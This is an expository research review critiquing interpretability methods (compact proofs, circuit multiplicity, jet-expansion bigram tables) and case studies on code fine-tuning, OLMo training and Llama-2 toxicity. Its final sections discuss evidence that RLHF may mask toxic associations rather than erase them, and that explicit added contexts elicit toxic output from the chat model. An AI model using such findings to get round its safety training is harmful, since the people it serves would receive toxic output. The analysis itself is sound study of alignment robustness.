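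Inserting activations can give misleading results, as can removing them. Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a model's state along a chosen direction can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, and called the resulting explanations illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. This dispute is separate from the problem of new inputs, which is also called an illusion.

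### Proving a minimum accuracy

All these tests use only a sample of possible inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used descriptions of small transformers to write such proofs.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLPs or layer normalisation. The weights showed that the head copies what it attends to and pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. The models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

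A proof uses this description to guarantee a minimum level of performance for the network. For any behavior the description leaves out, the proof uses the worst case. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values possible.

| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
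| Cubic | The split into a direct path and two attention tables | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also the pattern of attention to larger numbers | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The cubic proof saves work by checking combinations of three numbers instead of four. This is enough because if one of these models is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixtures of those inputs.

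The shorter proofs guarantee less because they take the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose two parts contribute 5 and 1 to the right answer's lead on one input, and 1 and 5 on another. The lead is 6 on both inputs, but adding the two separate minimums guarantees only 2. If the second part depends mostly on something the first part also depends on, the proof can move the second part's average into the first part before taking the minimum. This raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

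The guarantee has to be judged together with the length of the proof, since brute force gives the best guarantee but explains nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Gross's group also found a direct link between the guarantee and faithfulness. Some proofs treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models where this was closer to true. The link was moderate, explaining 41 per cent of the variance for the strategy where it was clearest.

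This method is hard to apply to a language model because the worst-case bounds on small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up. If they are right, a description could be very accurate and still not yield a useful proof. The method also needs a formal definition of success, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for continuing a news story.

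*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, which compares a circuit with the network itself. It requires that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region,

where f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the network's, and the region surrounds a set of chosen examples. This rules out a circuit that matches the examples and fails just next to them. But the guarantee assumes one fixed set of replacement values for everything outside the circuit, so the choice of ablation still matters.

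### When most of the output is left over

An n-gram table will fail most of these tests as a description of the whole model. Chen and colleagues defend it as a partial description, like a few frequencies from a signal's spectrum.

Unlike the energies of frequencies in a spectrum, however, the contributions of paths through a network can cancel. Two frequencies with strengths of 3 and 4 carry 9 and 16 units of energy, so the signal has 25 in total. But one path may raise a token's logit by 3 while the remaining paths lower it by 3, and then the bigram appears near the top of the table without affecting any prediction. The more the remaining paths contribute, the more they can cancel, so someone has to show that the network uses the extracted part.

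Subtracting the token's embedding from the final stream alone removes the direct path without changing any block's input. In the toy network on "pay at", the final stream is (7, 1) and the embedding is (4, 0), so the subtraction leaves (3, 1).

| | "least" | "once" | "home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits with the direct path | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logits without it | 3.13 | 2.68 | 2.24 |
| Probability with the direct path | 67% | 24% | 9% |
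| Probability without it | 49% | 31% | 20% |

The network uses the path, since removing it lowers the probability of "least" by 18 percentage points. But the logit of "least" rises, because normalisation raises all three logits, while its lead over "home" falls from 2 to 0.89. The same shared offset that distorts cosine similarity can therefore distort an ablation that reports only one token's logit, as Chen and colleagues do when they remove MLPs and heads. The path's own table also overstates the path's effect, giving "least" a lead of 2.83 over "home" when the path adds only 1.11 to that lead in the full network.

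In a real model, one could take a few hundred bigrams from the top, middle and bottom of the table, find ordinary texts that contain the first token of each, and make the same subtraction. If the network uses the table, removing the path should hurt high-scoring continuations more than low-scoring ones or other words of similar frequency. A table with shuffled rows should not predict these differences. For a path through an MLP, one would subtract the MLP's actual output in each text, because that may differ from its output on a raw embedding.

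This experiment needs text, but only to check the table, not to build it.

### Several descriptions that all pass

Different descriptions of the same model can all pass every test of their outputs. This always happens with jet expansions, because choosing other centres and weights gives different paths that add up to the same total once the remainder is included.

Using only the direct path avoids the choice of weights, but the resulting table still depends on how the network splits its computation between that path and the attention block. Suppose we add (0, 4) to every embedding in the toy network and adjust the attention block's bias terms so that it subtracts (0, 4) from what it reads and from what it writes. The embedding of "at" becomes (4, 4) and the attention output becomes (1, −3), which still add up to (5, 1). If the block reads the stream without normalisation, the new network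 gives exactly the same output as the old one on every text. But its direct path gives "least", "once" and "home" logits of 3, 4 and 5, so its bigram table predicts "home" after "at", where the old table predicted "least".

Each table is correct for its own network's weights, even though the two networks give the same output for every input. A table is therefore evidence about where a network stores a prediction, as well as which bigrams it has learned.

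Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted competing explanations in networks small enough to check every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

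They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

XOR has only four possible inputs without noise, so many circuits can easily pass the test. But bigger networks had the same problem. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

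Choosing the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output does not always identify the true mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone and B alone both reproduce the output, and they are equally small circuits. Intervening on a single node distinguishes them from the true mechanism. If the input is 1 and we set A to 0, the real network still outputs 1 because B is still 1, but the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes gives the right output for every such intervention.

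Language models contain backups like this too. Yavuz tested three models, each with one to two billion parameters, on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the first-step question made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while copying those of random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer.

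Separate subsets were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead and in 4 of 13 where it had a large one, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results. An explanation that names one set of neurons as *the* mechanism would be wrong in most of these cases, even though removing or replacing those neurons does change the answer.

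Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept several explanations if they all work. But explanations that agree on ordinary inputs may disagree on other inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the different circuits it obtained were not functionally interchangeable.

Some of the variety among descriptions is also harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one circuit has different interpretations at different levels of detail, and that every circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. Two descriptions conflict only if they disagree at the same level, for example about which of two attention heads copies a name.

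### A checklist for a claimed extraction

1. **What does the description cover?** A table for one path can leave a large remainder. A description of the model's whole prediction cannot.
2. **Could it have seen the answer?** Look for rules chosen after the model's prediction, weights optimised on the test sentence, and readouts that use the final state.
3. **Does the score measure predictions?** Ask for top-1 agreement and a distance between probabilities, with the spread across texts as well as the average. Accept a cosine only after subtracting the means, and never alone.
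4. **What is the baseline?** Useful comparisons are word frequencies, corpus bigrams, and the same extraction method applied to a network with random weights.
5. **Which inputs are new in kind?** Fresh samples from the same collection of text do not count. Longer inputs, other subjects and other languages do.
6. **What replaced the ablated parts?** Zeros, averages and resampled values remove different information. A result that holds for only one of them needs an explanation.
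7. **Is the effect specific?** Removing the described part should hurt the predicted token more than unrelated tokens, and more than removing a random part of the same size does.
8. **What survives a second extraction?** Repeat it with different centres, weights or random starting points, and trust the entries that stay the same.
9. **Can it predict an edit?** Write down what a particular change to the network should do to the probabilities, then make the change.

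## Using extracted tables to compare models, follow training and measure toxicity

A table that leaves out most of a model's output can still help compare two versions of that model. Both tables cover the same paths, so if a pair's score differs between them, the weights on those paths must differ. Chen and colleagues used jet bigrams this way to look for the effects of code fine-tuning, to follow a model through pretraining (its initial training on a large body of text) and to measure toxicity.

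One could also subtract one model's weights from the other's, but the result is unreadable. Chen and colleagues point out in the 2024 version that subtraction also requires both models to have the same architecture, while comparing bigram tables requires only a shared vocabulary.

A pair's score can change during training because the model has learned or forgotten the pair, or because the association has moved to another part of the network. Chang and Bergen found that bigram subnetworks spread out during pretraining, with a growing share of their weights in attention blocks. Jet bigrams skip attention, so a pair could rank lower in the table while the full model still predicts it just as strongly.

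### Code fine-tuning

CodeLlama-7B is a version of Llama-2-7B with further training on program code, and CodeLlama-Python-7B specialises in the language Python. Chen and colleagues extracted the 1,000 highest-scoring bigrams from each of the three models, saved them as lists and compared them side by side. They printed roughly every fiftieth entry. These are some of the rows, with ranks counted from 0:

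| Rank | Llama-2 (original) | CodeLlama | CodeLlama-Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "more" + "than" | "like" + "wise" | "like" + "wise" |
| 150 | "all" + "erg" | "get" + "ters" | "no" + "isy" |
| 350 | "Just" + "ified" | "gebiet" + "s" | "as" + "cii" |
| 700 | "ag" + "ged" | "add" + "itionally" | "**" + "kwargs" |
| 850 | "Tom" + "orrow" | "process" + "ors" | "Assert" + "ions" |

Python programmers write "**kwargs" to let a function accept any number of named arguments, and the pair has no use in ordinary English. Chen and colleagues also count "getters" and "Assertions" as code-related. They conclude that researchers can use the comparison to confirm whether fine-tuning has taught a model about its target domain.

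The printed rows are too few to support much of this. The 2024 version has 19 rows, and the 2026 version drops one. If we count "ascii" (a standard for encoding text), the Python model has three code-related entries out of 19 and Llama-2 has none. If three such entries were placed at random in the two columns, all three would land in the Python column about 11 per cent of the time. Llama-2's list could also contain many code-related pairs that the sample missed. If 100 of its top 1,000 pairs were code-related, a random sample of 19 would miss all of them about 13 per cent of the time.

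Reading across a row can also mislead. The Llama-2 entry at rank 700 is "agged", but "**kwargs" could be at rank 710 in the same list. Even if two models had the same 1,000 pairs in a different order, two samples of 19 would usually have no pair in common.

Readers also easily notice the changes they expect. CodeLlama-7B's column includes the German fragment "gebiet" + "s", but nobody would conclude that training on code had taught the model German. "Assertions" and "processors" are also ordinary English words, so only "**kwargs" is clearly about code.

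Most of this is easy to fix, because the full lists exist. One could choose a set of code-related tokens in advance and count them in all 1,000 entries of each list. A better method would be to subtract the two scores of every pair in the vocabulary and rank the pairs by how much they changed, which avoids the arbitrary cut-off at 1,000. The comparison also needs a model fine-tuned on something other than code, such as Llama-2-7B's chat version. If its list gained as many code-related pairs as CodeLlama's, code training would not explain the gain.

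"**kwargs" shows that these short paths in the Python model encode at least one clearly code-specific association. But asking the model to write programs is a more direct way to check whether code training worked. A bigram comparison would be more useful for finding changes that nobody thought to test for, and for that purpose the unexplained German fragment is at least as interesting as "**kwargs".

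### Following OLMo-7B through training

The second case study uses snapshots of OLMo-7B from a training run of 555,000 steps and about 2.5 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring bigrams at six points in the run. The table below shows the ranks of three of these bigrams, with 1 as the highest, and how many bigrams in each top ten are also in the final top ten.

| Training step | "at least" | "&amp" | "make sure" | Shared with the final top ten |
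|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 100,000 | 2 | – | – | 3 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 3 | – | 7 |
| 300,000 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 400,000 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 555,000 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Before training, the weights are random and so are the top pairs, such as "yaml Adam" and "Horse dismant". By step 200,000 nearly all of them are recognisable, though four of the top ten changed between then and step 300,000. None changed between steps 300,000 and 400,000. Chen and colleagues say the top ten stabilises around step 200,000, which is true of its readability but not of which pairs it contains.

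They also say that training quickly suppresses the random early pairs, and give "VENT thanks" as an example. But "VENT thanks" is fifth in their list at step 100,000, almost a fifth of the way through training. It was not in the top ten at step 0, so it does not look like a simple leftover from the random starting weights.

Chen and colleagues measure learning speed with the hit ratio, which is the share of a training step's top 1,000 entries that also appear in the final top 1,000, treated as the correct answers. The ratio keeps rising steadily long after the first 50,000 steps, by which point the training loss has almost stopped improving. They take this as a sign of significant changes in behaviour that the loss does not capture well.

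The hit ratio always reaches 1 at the last step, whatever the model has learned, because the final list is then compared with itself. It would also rise if the model were only drifting. If arbitrary new pairs replaced a tenth of the list every 50,000 steps, the overlap with the final list would climb from about 31 per cent near the start to 100 per cent at the end, although the list never improved. The final list also contains any mistakes and fragments the model ended up with. Its top ten includes "iums", the end of a word.

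A fixed target outside the model avoids this problem. Chang and Bergen counted bigrams in a corpus and estimated how well a subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reproduce them at each snapshot of Pythia 1B. The correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the last step, 143,000. A measure of bigram knowledge can therefore peak early and then fall, which a hit ratio against the final snapshot cannot show at the end of training. The two studies used different models and different parts of them, so this result does not show that OLMo's bigrams also got worse.

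Chen and colleagues have a second measure that does use outside data. It adds up the direct path's probabilities for 1,000 bigrams, weighting each by how often its first token occurs in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus:

total mass = Σ P_t(z₂|z₁) · P_D(z₁),

where P_t is the direct path's probability at step t and P_D is the token's frequency in the corpus. For example, if "at" makes up 0.5 per cent of the corpus and the path gives "least" a probability of 0.4 after it, the pair contributes 0.002. The total rises over training, which they read as growing agreement with real text.

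The paper is ambiguous about where the 1,000 pairs come from, which affects how to interpret the rise. If they are the most common pairs in the corpus, a higher total means the path gives more probability to continuations that people write. If they are the model's own top pairs, the total can rise just because pairs with more common first tokens enter the list.

Either way, the plotted total only reaches about 0.02, so these pairs involve a small part of the text, and the list can change a lot without much effect on the loss. This could explain the gap between the two curves without the hidden learning that Chen and colleagues suggest.

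The score for "at least" rises and then falls during training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first overestimates how likely "least" is to follow "at", then lowers that estimate as it trains on more of the words that can follow "at". They compare this with "&amp", part of the HTML code for an ampersand, which has only one likely continuation and one likely predecessor. Its score rises gradually and then levels off. They also look at "make sure", where both words occur in many other combinations and the score is still rising at the end of training.

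The explanation for "at least" is plausible. Chang and Bergen describe a similar pattern in whole models, which resemble a bigram model most closely early in training and then become less like it. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetwork matched the bigrams best more than 2,000 steps after the full model did, and it later needed more weights to match them equally well. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reuses the subnetwork's weights for subtler predictions.

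But a falling score on short paths has at least two possible causes. The model's overall estimate of "least" after "at" may have dropped, or the prediction may have shifted to attention blocks, which can detect whether the sentence is about a quantity. Running every snapshot on real sentences containing "at" and recording the full model's probability for "least" could distinguish the two. If that probability stayed high while the table's score fell, the association would have moved to the attention blocks rather than weakened. The general claim about different kinds of pair also needs more examples, since the published curves include only one pair of each kind.

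### Toxic pairs before and after alignment training

The third case study compares Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-chat, which was trained further to hold conversations and avoid harmful answers. That training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. On ToxiGen, a benchmark built around machine-generated hate speech, the original model has a toxicity score of 21.25 and the chat version has a score of 0.

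Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the toxic associations had also gone from the weights. They start from a list of toxic words, collect the token pairs associated with those meanings, and add up the table's probabilities:

M = Σ P(z₂|z₁), over all pairs (z₁, z₂) in the set.

The result, which they call the toxic mass, barely changes. The slides for their conference talk give different values for the same two models:

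| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, both versions | 0.03445 | 0.03377 | 2.0% |
| Conference slides | 0.102 | 0.093 | 8.8% |

Neither the paper nor the slides by Chen and colleagues explain the difference. A change of units alone can't account for it, because the slides' value is 2.96 times the paper's for the original model and 2.75 times for the chat model. A different word list or choice of paths could produce both the higher values and the larger fall. In both sets of figures, the toxic mass falls by much less than the ToxiGen score. But the measure is not yet a stable index, because its relative change is more than four times as large in the slides as in the paper.

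The formula also has weaknesses. It gives every pair the same weight, however rare its first token is, whereas the total mass in the OLMo study accounts for frequency. A few pairs can also dominate the sum. If one pair has a probability of 0.030 and the other 49 add up to 0.004, halving those 49 probabilities lowers the total by only 6 per cent.

It is also unclear how closely the pairs relate to toxic behaviour. The tokeniser probably splits many slurs into pieces, and for those words the score measures whether the model can finish the word once it has begun. A model that rarely produces toxic text might keep that ability, since it is part of knowing how the word is spelled. As Chen and colleagues say, the measure doesn't need the curated prompts that ordinary benchmarks use, but its result depends on the word list, which is also a small curated dataset.

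### Masking, or paths that hardly move?

Chen and colleagues conclude that RLHF appears to mask toxic knowledge rather than erase it. In their short conference talk, they also report that refusal mass rises more clearly than toxic mass falls. Refusal mass is the corresponding measure for pairs associated with declining a request (presumably pairs such as "I" + "cannot"). On this reading, alignment training adds refusals but leaves the toxic associations in place. Chen and colleagues say that alignment "often looks more like masking", and their slides limit the point to the models they tested. The paper plots the refusal mass for each MLP path but gives no totals.

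Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning of any kind barely changes the short paths, except for token pairs that are common in its training texts. Because Llama-2 has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, training changes a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the text the model reads, apart from weight decay. If the first piece of a slur almost never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its embedding barely changes, and neither does the direct path from it. Training on polite conversations, cooking recipes or legal contracts would then leave the toxic mass about equally intact.

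The rise in refusal mass and the appearance of "**kwargs" show that short paths can change during training. Both fit this account well if short paths change mainly for pairs that are common in the training data. Chat training contains many refusals and code training contains many examples of "**kwargs", while toxic pairs are rare in both.

The accounts differ on how to interpret the unchanged toxic mass. If short paths hardly change, the mass would stay the same even in a model that had lost all its toxic behaviour. Suppose the direct path gives a toxic token a logit of 2 and a neutral one a logit of 1, so the table lists probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. Fine-tuning then makes a later block always subtract 5 from the toxic token's logit. The model now produces the toxic token 1.8 per cent of the time, but the table still lists 73 per cent.

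Measuring the toxic mass of a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned for something unrelated to safety would help a lot in deciding between them. CodeLlama-7B is an obvious first choice because Chen and colleagues have already extracted its bigrams, but the paper reports toxic mass only for the original and chat models. If CodeLlama's toxic mass also fell by about 2 per cent, the small change in the chat model would not be evidence about alignment in particular. If it fell by much more, the paths can clearly lose toxic associations, and the chat model's stability would need an explanation.

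CodeLlama is an imperfect control because it differs from the chat model in the amount of further training as well as in subject. A better control would be Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on harmless conversations that contain no refusals, for as many training steps as the chat model. It would also help to compute the change for neutral word pairs with the same starting probabilities as the toxic ones. This needs no new model and would show whether a fall of 2 or 9 per cent is more than the probabilities in the table ordinarily change.

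These controls test whether alignment affects toxic pairs more than other training does, but not whether the measure can detect erasure. Testing that requires a model that lacks the knowledge, such as one trained from scratch on text without the listed words. Its toxic mass should be far below 0.034. If it isn't, the measure is picking up something other than that knowledge.

### Evidence from what the chat model writes

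The model's behaviour provides the better evidence against complete erasure. Chen and colleagues took challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing whether models continue them in a toxic way. They added short, increasingly explicit contexts before the prompts, and a separate classifier judged whether the models' continuations were toxic.

| Added context | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds |
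|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 23% | 15 | 2.1 |
| Very mild | 49% | 35% | 14 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 64% | 64% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 88% | 84% | 4 | 1.4 |

The chat model is clearly less toxic with no added context, but the two models are close with medium or hard context. Some narrowing is inevitable when both figures approach 100 per cent, but the odds, which allow for this, also move closer together. The gap does not shrink steadily, because it is smaller with medium context than with hard.

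The chat model can therefore still write toxic text, despite its ToxiGen score of 0. This conclusion does not depend on bigram tables. The table's contribution also looks modest, since a few explicit prompts had already revealed the ability that the toxic mass was meant to uncover.

Even so, toxic output after explicit context need not come from toxic associations in the weights. A model with induction heads could copy an insult from the added context without having learned anything about insults in training. One could separate the two cases by counting only the toxic words in the continuation that did not occur in the prompt, since these would be much stronger evidence of stored knowledge.

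Chang and Bergen's work gives some independent support to the idea that associations can outlast the behaviour they once produced, because their bigram subnetworks persist long after the full model has stopped predicting like a bigram model. However, they studied ordinary pretraining, not safety training. Their result is also expected under either account of the chat model, since old associations survive in the weights in both.

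Whether such associations are masked or erased depends partly on what "erased" means. In the example with the subtracted logit, the toxic association remains on the direct path, but no prompt can bring the behaviour back if the subtraction applies in every context. If the subtraction happens only when the model detects a harmful request, a prompt that avoids detection will bring the behaviour back. The bigram table is the same in both cases because it omits the block that performs the subtraction.

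Further training can test how easily the toxic behaviour returns. One could fine-tune both the chat model and a model that never saw toxic material on a small number of toxic texts, then compare how many examples each needs to reach the same level of toxicity on new subjects. If the chat model needs far fewer, it had kept much of the knowledge. Repeating the test on several models would also check whether toxic mass is a useful index, since it should be higher for the models that relearn faster.
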